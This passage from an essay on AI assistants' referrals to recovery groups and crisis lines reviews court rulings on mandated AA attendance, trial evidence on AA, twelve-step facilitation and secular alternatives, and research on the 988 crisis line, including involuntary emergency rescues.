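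Several courts have accepted that a real choice removes the constitutional problem. Berzon's opinion mentions a 1994 Californian case and a 2001 case from Washington state in which the person challenging AA or NA lost because other programmes were available. The principle may not be quite universal. SMART Recovery's *Court Cases and Mandated 12-Step Attendance*, a summary by AA's best-known secular rival, notes that a federal appeals court in New York ruled for an atheist on probation without saying that an alternative would have removed the violation.

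The alternative also has to be one the person can use. In *Miller v. Marshall* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, an atheist prisoner had spent two years asking for secular treatment. By his account, all he received was a single page headed "A Humanist Alternative to AA's Twelve Steps". The judge ordered the state to stop making its programme a condition of his parole. An assistant fails in a similar way if it describes AA in detail and then adds "or a secular group" without naming one the person can attend.

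The case closest to an assistant's position supports the options view less. *Freedom from Religion Foundation v. McCallum* (Posner, 2003) concerned parole officers in Milwaukee who sometimes recommended Faith Works, a Christian halfway house. They also had to offer a secular house, and they explained that Faith Works was Christian and that the recommendation wasn't binding. They did not recommend it to people with no Christian identity or interest in religion. The court found this lawful. "Suggestion is not a synonym for coercion," Posner wrote, and a choice can be free even when one option is plainly more attractive.

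Faith Works' programme lasted nine months and the secular houses' programmes lasted three. Posner also observed that the houses admitted people by different criteria, so reoffending rates couldn't show which house was better. This selection bias is a good reason to be modest about rankings. But the court still allowed officers to say which house they thought best for a particular person. The McCallum case is therefore a precedent for an assistant recommending the service it favours while also offering a real alternative.

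The analogy is limited because an assistant can't send anyone back to prison, and a user who dislikes its answer can ignore it. The Establishment Clause restricts governments, so a private company doesn't violate it by having its assistant recommend only AA. Berzon also expressly left open whether officials may encourage people to attend AA without forcing them. The moral concern for people who have little room to look elsewhere still applies. A frightened person who asks a chatbot for help and receives one name may assume that nothing else exists. If that one group is religious, they may give up on help altogether, when the assistant could have named a secular group in one more sentence.

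The rulings would matter much more directly if a probation department used an assistant to assign people to treatment. The state would then be imposing the treatment and could punish anyone who refused it, so a model that had learned to favour AA could put the department in the same position as Inouye's parole officer.

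## What research shows about 12-step groups and their alternatives

The judges in the prison cases didn't have to decide whether AA works. An assistant will find that question harder to avoid, because people choosing between AA, SMART Recovery and a counsellor usually want to know which is most likely to help.

### Why AA is hard to test

The only requirement for joining AA is a willingness to stop drinking, according to *Alcoholics anonymous and recovery in Türkiye*, and it keeps no membership list. It expects much more of people who stay. According to *Alcoholism Treatment in the United States* (1994), new members were supposed to attend 90 meetings in 90 days, work through the twelve steps, and take advice from a sponsor, an established member who supports a newcomer.

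Researchers can't easily test AA by sending half of a group of drinkers to meetings and keeping the other half away for a year. They can't bar anyone from a free meeting that is open to all, and drinkers who would agree to stay away may not be typical. Sending people who don't want to go isn't a fair test either. *Estimating the efficacy of Alcoholics Anonymous without self-selection bias*, a British commentary from Drug and Alcohol Findings, describes a 1999 review that found only three randomized trials of AA itself, all with people under pressure to attend. Those sent to AA did no better, and possibly worse, than those sent to professional treatment or left to manage on their own, but the trials had serious flaws.

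Most other studies follow people who chose to attend, and selection bias can greatly inflate their results. In one study cited in *Alcoholism Treatment in the United States*, 91% of AA sponsors reported complete or stable recovery. But members generally become sponsors because they have stayed sober, so the figure is very weak evidence of what AA does for a newcomer. Pooling such studies doesn't remove the bias, which is why Slate Star Codex's *Alcoholics Anonymous* rejects the favourable result of an analysis that combined 173 of them.

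Some of AA's critics rely on figures with a similar weakness. *The Sober Truth* (2014), by the psychiatrist Lance Dodes and Zachary Dodes, puts AA's success rate at 5% to 10%. The main criticism of this estimate is that it has no comparison group. It also depends heavily on how one counts people who try AA briefly and leave.

Suppose 100 people go to their first AA meeting. A year later, 20 still attend, 8 of them are sober, and everyone who left is drinking. A critic can report a success rate of 8%, and a supporter who counts only the people who stayed can report 40%. Both are correct, but neither figure shows how many of the 100 would have been sober if they had never gone. If the answer is 3, AA helped 5 people. If it is 8, AA made no difference, and if it is 12, AA did harm.

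### The Cochrane reviews of 2006 and 2020

Researchers can get around part of the problem by randomizing whether a counsellor encourages a patient to attend AA, as they do in trials of twelve-step facilitation (TSF). Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has reviewed these trials twice and reached very different conclusions.

The 2006 review, by Ferri, Amato and Davoli, concluded that no experimental studies had "unequivocally demonstrated the effectiveness" of AA or TSF. Critics of AA widely quoted this line. *Addiction, 12-Step Programs, and Evidentiary Standards* points out that they less often quoted the reviewers' statement that there was also no conclusive evidence that AA cannot help people achieve abstinence. The review left open whether AA works, so anyone who cited it as proof that AA fails misread it.

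The 2020 review *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder*, which Ferri also co-wrote, covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. Its main result comes from two trials with 1,936 participants. The larger, Project MATCH, compared TSF with CBT and with motivational enhancement therapy, a short treatment meant to strengthen a person's own reasons for changing. The smaller compared case management with counselling that helped people build a social network supportive of sobriety, including through AA. About 42% of people in the 12-step treatments were continuously abstinent at 12 months, compared with 35% in the others (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42).

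The absolute difference is 7 percentage points, so a clinic would have to give about 14 people (100 ÷ 7) TSF instead of another treatment for one extra person to be abstinent. Doctors call this the number needed to treat. If 35% of people succeed with the other treatments, the confidence interval runs from a gain of only about 1 point (one extra person in 95) to nearly 15 points (one in 7).

These figures compare TSF with other professional treatments rather than with no treatment. They also don't mean that AA has a 42% success rate, since the people in these trials had sought help and were receiving counselling.

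New data explain only part of the change in verdict between 2006 and 2020. Project MATCH, whose findings were published in the 1990s, supplied 1,726 of the 1,936 participants behind the main result. The 2020 review reexamined those findings using a clearly defined outcome, continuous abstinence, on which TSF does well. AA gives members medallions for lengths of sobriety, so we would expect an AA-based treatment to have its largest advantage on this outcome.

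At 12 months, the advantage on the other outcomes is smaller or too uncertain to establish. The table compares the results of TSF that followed a written manual with those of treatments based on other theories.

| Outcome at 12 months | Average difference with TSF | 95% confidence interval | People | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous abstinence | 1.21 times as likely | 1.03 to 1.42 times | 1,936 | High |
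| Share of days abstinent | 3.0 points higher | 4.4 lower to 10.4 higher | 1,999 | Very low |
| Drinks per drinking day | 0.17 fewer | 1.11 fewer to 0.77 more | 1,516 | Moderate |
| Share of days with heavy drinking | 5.5 points lower | 14.2 lower to 3.1 higher | 91 | Low |
| Score for harm caused by drinking | 2.9 points lower | 6.8 lower to 1.0 higher | 1,762 | Moderate |

TSF may leave more people completely sober without clearly increasing the average number of sober days. Filter's *So Alcoholics Anonymous Is “Proven” to Work After All?* emphasizes this result, arguing that people in the other treatments had just as many sober days in total and that the 12-step treatments often did worse on critical measures.

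An invented example shows how the first part of that argument could be right. Suppose people in both treatments are sober on 80% of days on average. If 42 in every 100 people in TSF never drink, the other 58 must drink on an average of about 126 days a year. If 35 in every 100 never drink with the other treatment, the other 65 must drink on an average of about 112 days. More people would then abstain completely with TSF, but those who still drank would drink more often. TSF might therefore appeal more to someone who wants to stop completely than to someone who mainly wants to drink less.

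However, the review doesn't establish that the totals are equal. The confidence interval for sober days runs from about 16 fewer a year to 38 more, so a sizeable benefit is still possible. All four uncertain averages in the table also slightly favour TSF, which is hard to reconcile with *Filter*'s claim that it often did worse. At 24 months, people who had received TSF were sober on about 47 more days a year (12.9 percentage points), and at 36 months on about 24 more (6.6 points). But the reviewers rated this evidence as low in certainty, and the 24-month figure comes from only 302 people.

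The review also found that 12-step programmes probably save money. In three economic studies, they reduced healthcare costs more than the alternatives did. In a fourth, costs fell with every treatment, but 12-step treatment could save more than motivational enhancement therapy for people with a poor prognosis. These savings matter more to a health service than to a person choosing a group, though they help explain why official bodies might recommend AA even if it were no better than CBT.

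### Whether the trials tested AA

Saitz thinks the review's size makes its evidence look stronger than it is. By his count, the main findings of effectiveness come from just over 3,000 of its 10,565 participants, and the effects are modest. The reviewers themselves saw a high risk of selection bias in 11 of the 27 studies. His most important objection is that the trials tested counselling or intensive referral, not AA itself. He accepts that AA may help some people, but doesn't consider the trials "solid evidence for substantial effectiveness".

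A patient in TSF spends weeks with a trained counsellor, who explains the steps, discusses the patient's doubts and asks how the last meeting went. Someone who only reads "try AA" in an assistant's reply gets none of this. A summary for family doctors, *Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-Step Facilitation Programs for Alcohol Use Disorder*, notes that many licensed addiction treatment providers offer TSF but that access to them is limited. Its title implies that AA is a kind of TSF, the confusion that worries Saitz.

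Official guidance can also blur the distinction. The Australian alcohol treatment guidelines' *Evidence for Alcoholics Anonymous’ Effectiveness* describes "AA and TSF interventions" as superior to other established treatments for achieving abstinence. The 2020 reviewers made that claim only for programmes that followed a manual. They concluded only that programmes without one may work as well as other treatments. An assistant that relied on the Australian wording could tell someone that AA works better than CBT, although no trial in the main result compared the two directly.

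The reviewers reasonably reply that TSF exists to get people into AA, so if it works better than CBT, AA is the most likely reason. Harvard Gazette's *Why does Alcoholics Anonymous work?* (2020) reports their view that 12-step programmes may succeed because they provide long-term, continuous support. People can attend meetings for as long as they want, whereas a course of counselling ends after a few months. TSF's advantage in continuous abstinence persisted at 24 and 36 months, which fits this explanation.

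If people become sober after counselling that encourages them to attend 12-step meetings, that doesn't prove the meetings helped, because counselling can have lasting effects of its own. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know whether people became sober because they went to more meetings.

### Separating the meetings from the motivation

In 2014, Keith Humphreys, Janet Blodgett and Todd Wagner tried to answer this by using instrumental variables to reanalyse trials that had randomly assigned patients to a treatment that promoted AA or to one that promoted it less or not at all.

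The method starts from the fact that people don't always follow their trial assignment. Some patients in the comparison group go to AA anyway, and some who are encouraged to go never do. Comparing everyone who went with everyone who didn't would reintroduce selection bias. Comparing the groups as assigned avoids that bias but measures the effect of encouragement, which is smaller than the effect of attendance if many people ignore the encouragement.

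The Incidental Economist's *Alcoholics Anonymous and the Challenge of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2015) describes a hypothetical trial in which half the participants would get the treatment regardless of their assignment and a quarter would never get it. Only the remaining quarter, whom economists call marginal patients, follow their random assignment.

Now add some invented results. There are 100 people in each group, and a year later 45 of those who received encouragement are sober, compared with 40 of the others. The calculation has three steps:

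1. Encouragement produced 5 extra sober people per 100.
2. It changed whether 25 people per 100 went to AA. The other 75 behaved the same way in both groups, so they can't account for the difference.
3. The 5 extra sober people must therefore come from those 25. Dividing 5 by 25 gives 20%, so going to AA raised the marginal patients' chance of being sober by 20 percentage points.

The coin toss is the "instrument". It changes how often people attend but is unrelated to their motivation, so motivation can't explain the result. The method works only if the instrument changes attendance substantially and affects drinking only through attendance. Researchers can check the first condition in their data but have to assume the second.

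Humphreys and his colleagues pooled five of the six comparisons they had data for, with 1,582 patients. Assignment to an AA-promoting treatment raised attendance from 6% of days to 18% over the first three months, and to 16% over 15 months, so the first condition held. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Isolating the Effect of Alcoholics Anonymous on Alcohol Consumption*, attending two more meetings a week was associated with 3.3 more sober days a month at three months. The relationship was slightly stronger at 15 months.

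The treatments raised average attendance from 6% to 18% of days, which is less than one extra meeting a week, so the figure for two meetings a week doesn't show their average effect. At the estimated rate, the increase would produce about 1.4 extra sober days a month. That is a modest gain, but many patients were already sober most of the time and had little room to improve.

The sixth comparison came from the part of Project MATCH that recruited 774 patients who had just finished inpatient or intensive outpatient treatment. Assignment raised their AA attendance from 28% of days to 40% over three months, but the extra meetings had no detectable effect on drinking. Humphreys suggests this is because these patients had long histories of treatment and AA, so any whom AA could help were already benefiting, and the rest were unlikely to start after many years without benefit.

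This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Drug and Alcohol Findings describes an earlier American study of people leaving inpatient treatment that also found no clear effect, even though its patients were not already attending so often. The researchers corrected for selection using two instruments, whether a patient could drive to meetings and whether their town had an AA group. Before the correction, people who attended were almost four times as likely to have stayed abstinent. Afterwards they were 1.7 times as likely, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the instruments were weak, since someone who owns a car may also have more money and more to lose by drinking.

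Selection bias can also make AA look *worse* than it is. Another study followed people who had contacted the treatment system but received no professional treatment other than detoxification. Correcting for selection roughly doubled the link between AA attendance and less severe drinking, possibly because the people who chose AA were those who found it hardest to stop alone. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a favourable comparison always exaggerates AA's benefits.

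The main objection to the 2014 analysis is that it assumes assignment affects drinking only through attendance. TSF counselling may itself lead some patients both to attend more meetings and to drink less. In the invented trial, if the counselling itself accounted for 3 of the 5 extra sober people, attendance would account for only 2, and the effect of attendance on the marginal patients would be 8 percentage points rather than 20.

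The calculation could also underestimate AA's effect. Patients in the comparison groups often received an active treatment such as CBT, which may reduce drinking by more than the counselling part of TSF does. The data can't show which error is larger. The absence of any effect in the Project MATCH aftercare group counts slightly against the idea that the counselling alone produces the benefit, because those patients received the counselling too. But after so much earlier treatment, they may have had as little to gain from more counselling as from more meetings.

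The 2014 analysis is therefore some evidence that attending AA helps, and it answers much of Saitz's objection. However, it doesn't independently confirm the Cochrane result, because Humphreys worked on both and both draw on Project MATCH.

It also applies only to patients in treatment who attend because someone encouraged them. In one respect these are the right people to study, since an assistant's referral makes a difference only to people who wouldn't have gone otherwise. But the patients in these trials had weeks of professional encouragement, and they lived in the United States, where AA meetings are familiar and easy to find. *Alcoholics anonymous and recovery in Türkiye* reports close to 1,000 AA members in that country, so a user in Ankara may have a very different experience from a user in Boston.

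### SMART Recovery, LifeRing and Women for Sobriety

Researchers know less about the secular groups. SMART Recovery teaches techniques from CBT and motivational counselling. *Piloting the integration of SMART Recovery* describes a programme with four parts: building motivation, coping with cravings, solving problems and leading a balanced life. Unlike AA, SMART trains the people who run its meetings, doesn't require them to have had an addiction, and accepts members who want to cut down rather than quit. A systematic review of its effects on problem drinking was inconclusive.

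Randomized trials of SMART are scarce, and they don't necessarily test what a newcomer would want to know. For example, *Overcoming Addictions, a Web-Based Application, and SMART Recovery* (Hester, Lenberg and colleagues, 2013) compared SMART's meetings and online resources with a web programme based on SMART's own methods. A trial like that can't show whether SMART works better than AA or than nothing.

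The best-known comparison with AA is a survey by Zemore, Lui and colleagues (2018), *A longitudinal study of the comparative efficacy of Women for Sobriety, LifeRing*. It followed 647 adults who had ever had an alcohol use disorder and were attending a 12-step group, SMART Recovery, LifeRing or Women for Sobriety. More than 80% answered the follow-up surveys at 6 and 12 months.

The researchers tested whether people who became more involved in their group went on to do better, and whether that link was stronger in some groups than in others. They found no significant differences between the groups and tentatively concluded that the secular groups are as effective as 12-step groups. However, the Recovery Research Institute's *Skipping Steps But Meeting Goals* notes that the study had limited statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

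A simpler comparison was less favourable to SMART, whose members had worse results than 12-step members on every outcome. LifeRing's members were also less likely to abstain from both alcohol and drugs. But 72% of 12-step members aimed for lifelong abstinence, compared with 67% of Women for Sobriety members, 58% of LifeRing members and 40% of SMART members. Once Zemore and colleagues took these goals into account, the differences in outcomes between groups were no longer significant.

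Differences in members' goals alone could produce a gap of this kind. Suppose that 80% of people who aim for lifelong abstinence are sober a year later, compared with 45% of everyone else, whichever group they attend. If 72% of one group's members have that aim, about 70% of its members will be sober after a year. If 40% of another group's members have it, 59% will be. The first group will look 11 points better even though the two are equally effective.

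Whether researchers should adjust for goals depends on how people came to have them. If people choose a goal and then look for a group that suits it, the adjustment removes a misleading difference. But the people in this study were already attending groups when they first described their goals. If months of AA meetings had persuaded some of them to aim for lifelong abstinence, and this helped them stay sober, the adjustment would remove part of AA's real effect. A study that asked people about their goals before their first meeting could distinguish these possibilities.

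Either way, the result gives an assistant another reason to ask whether someone wants to stop or cut down before suggesting a group.

Zemore's team at the Alcohol Research Group has since enlarged the study. The group had planned to add 800 people to the original sample, but the combined sample of 1,152 implies about 500 additions. Because it includes the original participants, the enlarged study is not an independent replication. Public Health Institute's *Alternatives to Alcoholics Anonymous are Just as Effective* reports that in the results, published in 2025, people's involvement in their group predicted how they fared, while their choice of group made no difference in the final models.

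In an interview published by the Alcohol Research Group, Zemore explained that the measure of involvement covers more than attendance, including whether people have a close friend or sponsor in the group, volunteer for it and have a regular meeting. Zemore concluded that all the groups are "highly effective". The study can't support that claim, because everyone in it was attending a group at the start, and people who are doing well may find it easier to make friends and volunteer. The researchers measured involvement before the outcome and adjusted for earlier drinking, which reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it.

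In October 2025 the Alcohol Research Group reported from the same data that people who attended only online were about half as likely to be abstinent six months later as people who attended only in person, and almost three times as likely to report alcohol problems. Assistants should therefore be careful about recommending only online meetings, even though it is easier to send someone a link than to get them to a meeting in person.

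Part of the explanation is that people who attended only online were less involved in their groups. But they were also less likely to want lifelong abstinence, and Recovery Research Institute's *Online vs in-person mutual-help groups* points out that the analysis didn't adjust for this difference. They still had better results for abstinence and heavy drinking than people who attended no meetings, though not for alcohol problems. By the 12-month survey, people who attended both online and in person had results similar to those who attended only in person. An assistant could reasonably offer an online meeting for tonight and suggest trying one in person later.

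The most recent comparison includes people who attended neither AA nor SMART. Kelly, Boorman and O'Connor (2026), in *A comparison of recovery benefits associated with participation in SMART Recovery*, followed 361 people making a new attempt to recover from alcohol use disorder. Kelly also led the 2020 Cochrane review. The participants chose which meetings to attend, if any, and the groups being compared were very different from the start.

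| Path chosen | People | Income of $50,000 or more | Heavy drinking days, start | Heavy drinking days, 6 months | In remission, 3 months | In remission, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART only | 76 | 72% | 32% | 13% | 47% | 42% |
| AA only | 72 | 26% | 33% | 22% | 40% | 36% |
| Both | 51 | 31% | 23% | 15% | 41% | 45% |
| Neither | 162 | 44% | 36% | 16% | 27% | 40% |

The people who chose SMART differed from those who chose AA in ways that could make SMART look more effective in the table. They were richer, better educated and more likely to be married. They had been through detoxification once on average, compared with four times for the people who chose AA, and fewer of them had ever been arrested. After adjusting for differences that predicted the outcomes, Kelly and colleagues found no significant difference between SMART and AA on any of the four main measures. They say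 their study can't show which path is more effective.

People in the SMART group improved about as much as those in the AA group, with far fewer meetings. In the last three months of the study, they attended on about 9 days, compared with 26 for the AA group. SMART's methods might work faster, but people with jobs, money and a spouse may also need less support, and SMART has fewer meetings to attend.

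People who chose neither group also improved, which makes these results harder to interpret. They cut their heavy drinking by more than half. Fewer of them were in remission at three months, but they had caught up by six. If we had seen only the AA and SMART groups, we might have credited the meetings with improvements that many people make without them. But the people who chose neither had less severe problems than those who chose AA, and 41% of them had recently used professional addiction or mental health services, so their improvement doesn't show that meetings are useless. Meetings may also speed up recovery, because the slower start among people who chose neither remained statistically significant, or nearly so, in most of the comparisons with the SMART group.

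All of these surveys began after people had chosen a group, and nearly all of the SMART and AA members had already been to meetings. The surveys therefore don't show whether someone who has repeatedly tried to stop drinking and goes to a first meeting because an assistant suggested it would keep attending or leave, perhaps because of the prayers.

### A short answer

If that person asked whether these groups work, an assistant could truthfully reply, "Counselling that encourages people to join AA has helped slightly more of them stay completely sober than other talking treatments have, about 42 in 100 compared with 35 after a year. Going to the meetings is probably part of the reason. People who choose secular groups such as SMART Recovery seem to do about as well, but the evidence is weaker, so it makes sense to pick a group that shares your goal and that you would keep going to."

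## What research shows about crisis lines

Someone who is thinking of suicide may contact a crisis line only once, whereas people can try several recovery groups before settling on one. Some American states now require chatbots to suggest a crisis line to such users, so it matters how these lines affect the people who contact them. Much of the research comes from the United States, where the main line is 988.

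### What happens during a contact

988 connects people to a network of more than 200 independent crisis centres. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, explains how calls, texts and chats reach them. A caller first chooses from a menu, which includes a Spanish service and a separate line for veterans. The system then sends the call to a centre near the caller's approximate location. It routes texts by the phone's area code and web chats by a zip code the person enters. If no local counsellor answers a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, it generally goes to a national backup centre.

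Counsellors must ask everyone about suicide. *The Problem with 988*, a critical report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues for the hotline Trans Lifeline, says counsellors ask whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have harmed themselves today. If either answer is yes, the counsellor asks more about the person's wish to die, their intentions, their ability to act on them and the support they have.

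The counsellor then tries to agree on a plan for staying safe. Under the network's policy, emergency services are the last resort. Drapeau (2024) explains in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* that counsellors must contact emergency services when a person at "imminent risk" can't or won't take steps to stay safe, or when a suicide attempt is already under way.

Testing a crisis line by leaving half its calls unanswered would be unethical, and the people turned away could call another line. Suicide is also rare, even among callers. If the line reduced suicides within a year from 10 to 8 in every 1,000 callers, a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

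Researchers can more easily randomize how counsellors are trained. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a trial by Gould and colleagues in which American centres received training in suicide intervention at different times. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 74% higher with a counsellor who had received the training. The counsellor's approach seems to matter, but callers in both groups reached a counsellor, so the trial doesn't show how much the line helps.

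### Distress during the call

Most studies compare callers at the start and end of a call, and usually find an improvement. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of services for suicidal adults, 16 of them on help by phone or text. Distress and suicidal thoughts consistently fell, except in a study of a moderated online forum, where 35% of users felt better, 12% felt worse and 53% noticed no change.

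Spahn and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of these studies. Hoffberg and colleagues graded 33 earlier studies, only two of which were randomized trials. They found that about 80% had a high risk of bias and concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking.

A before-and-after comparison can't show how much a call helped, because the caller's distress might have changed without it. Suppose callers' distress averages 8 out of 10 when the counsellor answers and 5 when the call ends. If it would have fallen to 6 over the same period without the call, the call accounts for only one of the three points. If it would have risen to 9, the call made a difference of four points.

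Many of the studies that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed also left out callers at the highest risk, and a survey at the end of a call misses anyone who has hung up. Some callers may say they feel safe because they fear the counsellor will send the police.

Some calls also go badly even when callers improve on average. In a study of 100 taped calls to an Australian line for young people, suicidal thoughts became less severe overall, but 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. Monitors who listened to 1,431 American calls in 2003 and 2004 found that helpers didn't ask half the callers about suicidal thoughts and fell below minimum standards in about 16% of calls. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. The national network has since introduced stricter guidelines. By 2014, a Californian study found that counsellors at network centres asked about current suicidal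 thoughts on 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres.

There is less evidence about what happens after the call. In one study that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, 44% of suicidal or distressed callers referred to mental health care went on to use it. In another, 79% of people who received follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. People can't be certain what they would otherwise have done, and those who agree to an interview may be the most grateful, but their testimony is still some evidence that the calls help.

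An assistant can truthfully tell someone that many people feel calmer by the end of a call, but it has much less evidence that the call will keep them safe next week.

### Suicides after the launch of 988

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a 2025 review, reported "some evidence" that crisis lines prevent suicide and called for research on how policies to support 988 affect deaths. Patel, Liu and Jena published such a study in *JAMA* in April 2026. It concerns the changes made in July 2022, when 988 replaced an older ten-digit number and the government greatly increased funding for crisis centres.

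Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the launch, so Patel and colleagues forecast the number. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), they used a seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average model. This kind of model predicts each figure from recent figures, figures for the same season in earlier years, and the errors in its latest predictions. It can also continue a long-term rise or fall. The researchers fitted the model to suicide figures from January 1999 until the launch, used it to forecast deaths to December 2024, and compared the forecast with the recorded deaths.

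They expected 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34, with a 95% interval from 38,924 to 40,878. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11%. (The Associated Press report by Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, gives the ages as 15 to 23, but Scientific American and AJMC both give 15 to 34.)

The forecast depends on the old pattern continuing. GAO reports that the American suicide rate rose by about 31% between 2003 and 2023, so a model fitted to those years will tend to predict more deaths. If the rise among young people was already ending for other reasons, actual deaths would have fallen below the forecast even without 988. The interval around the forecast doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated on the assumption that the pattern holds.

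Patel and colleagues got a similar result when they left the pandemic years out of the baseline. They also found no significant change in cancer deaths, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, so a general problem with the death records is unlikely. England, which made no comparable change to its crisis lines, had no similar fall in suicides among young people. This makes an international trend a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other American changes, such as wider access to mental health care.

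Suicides among people aged 65 or over, who use 988 less, were 4.5% below the forecast. If that figure reflects a general decline that affected young people equally, 988 could account for the remaining reduction among young people of about 6.5 percentage points, or 2,600 deaths. The general decline among young people could have been larger or smaller than 4.5%.

The comparison between states is some of the best evidence for an effect, but it also suggests that 988 may not explain the whole gap:

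| States | Rise in answered calls per month | Suicides below forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the largest rise | 146% | 18.2% |
| Ten with the smallest rise | 24% | 10.6% |

If answered calls save lives, we would expect a larger reduction in suicides where calls rose most. But suicides were also well below the forecast in states where calls rose only modestly. Extrapolating in a straight line from the two groups suggests that suicides would have been about 9% below the forecast in a state with no rise in calls. Two points are too few for a reliable line, and 988 may have helped in other ways, such as by paying for more staff. Still, much of the 11% reduction could have come from something else. For example, states that promoted 988 heavily may also have spent more on other mental health services.

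The study is therefore evidence that expanding the line saved lives, but it doesn't establish how many. Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, who wasn't involved, called the results "very heartening" but told Shastri that she wanted to see other researchers replicate them. Because 988 replaced an existing line, the study also can't show how many lives the old one was saving. An assistant shouldn't tell anyone that calling 988 will cut their risk of suicide by 11%, since the figure describes a whole population, most of whom never called.

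### Answer rates and waiting times

Official statistics mostly show whether someone answers. GAO found that SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the 988 crisis line, measures the line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share that counsellors answer and the average wait. SAMHSA's long-term goal for 988 is to save lives, but the near-term targets GAO describes are about routing and answering contacts. GAO was reviewing capacity, so its report doesn't show whether callers do better.

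An assistant can still use these figures to improve a referral. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the share of calls answered rose from about 83% to 90%, and the average wait never exceeded 39 seconds in any month. The average wait for a reply to a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. An assistant could reasonably suggest that someone call if they can talk. It could tell someone who can't risk being overheard that they can text instead, but that a reply may take several minutes.

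Polls of users come closer to measuring outcomes. In NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026), 75% of people who had contacted 988, or knew someone who had, said they or their loved one got the help they needed, up from 55% in 2023. But only 189 people answered this question in 2026 and 92 in 2023, and a poll can't reach anyone who died.

### How often counsellors send help without consent

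The most serious dispute about harm concerns involuntary rescue. Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network, has long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Drapeau, who works for Vibrant, breaks this figure down using reports from some of the network's centres between October 2019 and September 2023.

These centres answered 1,968,317 calls, and counsellors sent emergency services on 38,759 of them, or 2.0%. The caller had agreed in 16,779 cases and had not agreed in 16,402, which is 0.8% of all calls. In the other 5,578 cases, responders couldn't find the person, and there is no record of whether the person had agreed. If none had agreed, the involuntary share would be 1.1%. A separate group of national backup centres reported an involuntary share of about 0.6%. "About one call in a hundred" is therefore a fair summary of how often counsellors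 sent emergency services without agreement.

The data are incomplete. Between 84 and 92 centres reported while Vibrant paid them extra to do so, but by the last quarter only 20 did. Centres that volunteer their figures may differ from those that don't. Centres also vary widely in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one did so on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

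An average over all callers is also a poor guide to the risk for those most likely to be rescued against their will. Counsellors judged callers to be at imminent risk on only about 3% of calls, and there were about a quarter as many involuntary rescues as imminent-risk calls. Drapeau warns that centres recorded the two figures separately, so they may not match exactly. But an earlier study of 491 imminent-risk calls also found that counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of cases. Someone who calls because they are lonely probably has a very small chance of an unwanted rescue, but the chance is much larger for someone who says they will kill themselves tonight and won't agree to any plan for staying safe.

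Leigh and colleagues argue that Vibrant's 2% figure is too low. They cite a 2022 survey in which crisis lines sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls across 21 states, and on 17.3% in one state. This is weak evidence about 988, because the survey included other crisis lines and didn't separate visits that callers wanted from visits they didn't. The median was also lower than the average, at 2.0%, because a few states had high figures.

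Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. They asked SAMHSA in July 2022 how often 988 counsellors intervene without consent and what happens to the people concerned. SAMHSA replied two years later but said nothing about emergency interventions, and Vibrant never completed their questionnaire. Drapeau's paper supplies some of the missing numbers, but its figures don't cover what happened after a counsellor sent help, including how often police came and how many people ended up in hospital or got hurt.

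Leigh and colleagues also object that 988 advertises itself as confidential without making clear that a counsellor can send responders against a caller's wishes. They want counsellors to disclose this at the start of every conversation and to send help only with consent. Their objection would matter even if such rescues were very rare. Their research included 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a mental health crisis. Some described police violence, forced medication and assault after a hotline sent responders. These accounts show that the harm can be serious, but not how common it is.

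One caller told the researchers that, even when suicidal, they begin calls by denying that they are a danger to themselves so that nobody calls the police. If many callers do this, a policy meant to protect the people in most danger could stop counsellors from recognising them.

The case for involuntary rescue is that doing nothing can also be fatal. Researchers monitored American crisis line calls in 2003 and 2004 and found that emergency services were sent in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress. Drapeau says this weak response led to the network's guidelines on imminent risk. The consent rule that Leigh and colleagues propose would require a counsellor to accept a refusal from someone who might have been grateful for help the next day.

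Both sides accept that counsellors can't reliably tell who is about to attempt suicide. Leigh and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of research in which professionals' predictions were little better than guesses, and Drapeau concedes that judgments of imminent risk are subjective. Counsellors will therefore inevitably send rescuers to some callers who weren't about to attempt suicide and miss some who were. Both sides also have interests in the dispute. Vibrant runs 988, and hotlines that reject involuntary rescue, such as Trans Lifeline, can't join the 988 network or receive its funding.

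### What involuntary hospitalization does

Some rescues end in a psychiatric hospital. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Doctors try to hospitalize the people in most danger, so simply comparing those they hospitalize with those they release wouldn't isolate the effect of hospitalization. But patients there usually see whichever emergency doctor is free, and some doctors hospitalize about 64% of the people they evaluate while others hospitalize 93%. The doctor's tendency to hospitalize can therefore serve as an instrumental variable, like random encouragement in the AA trials.

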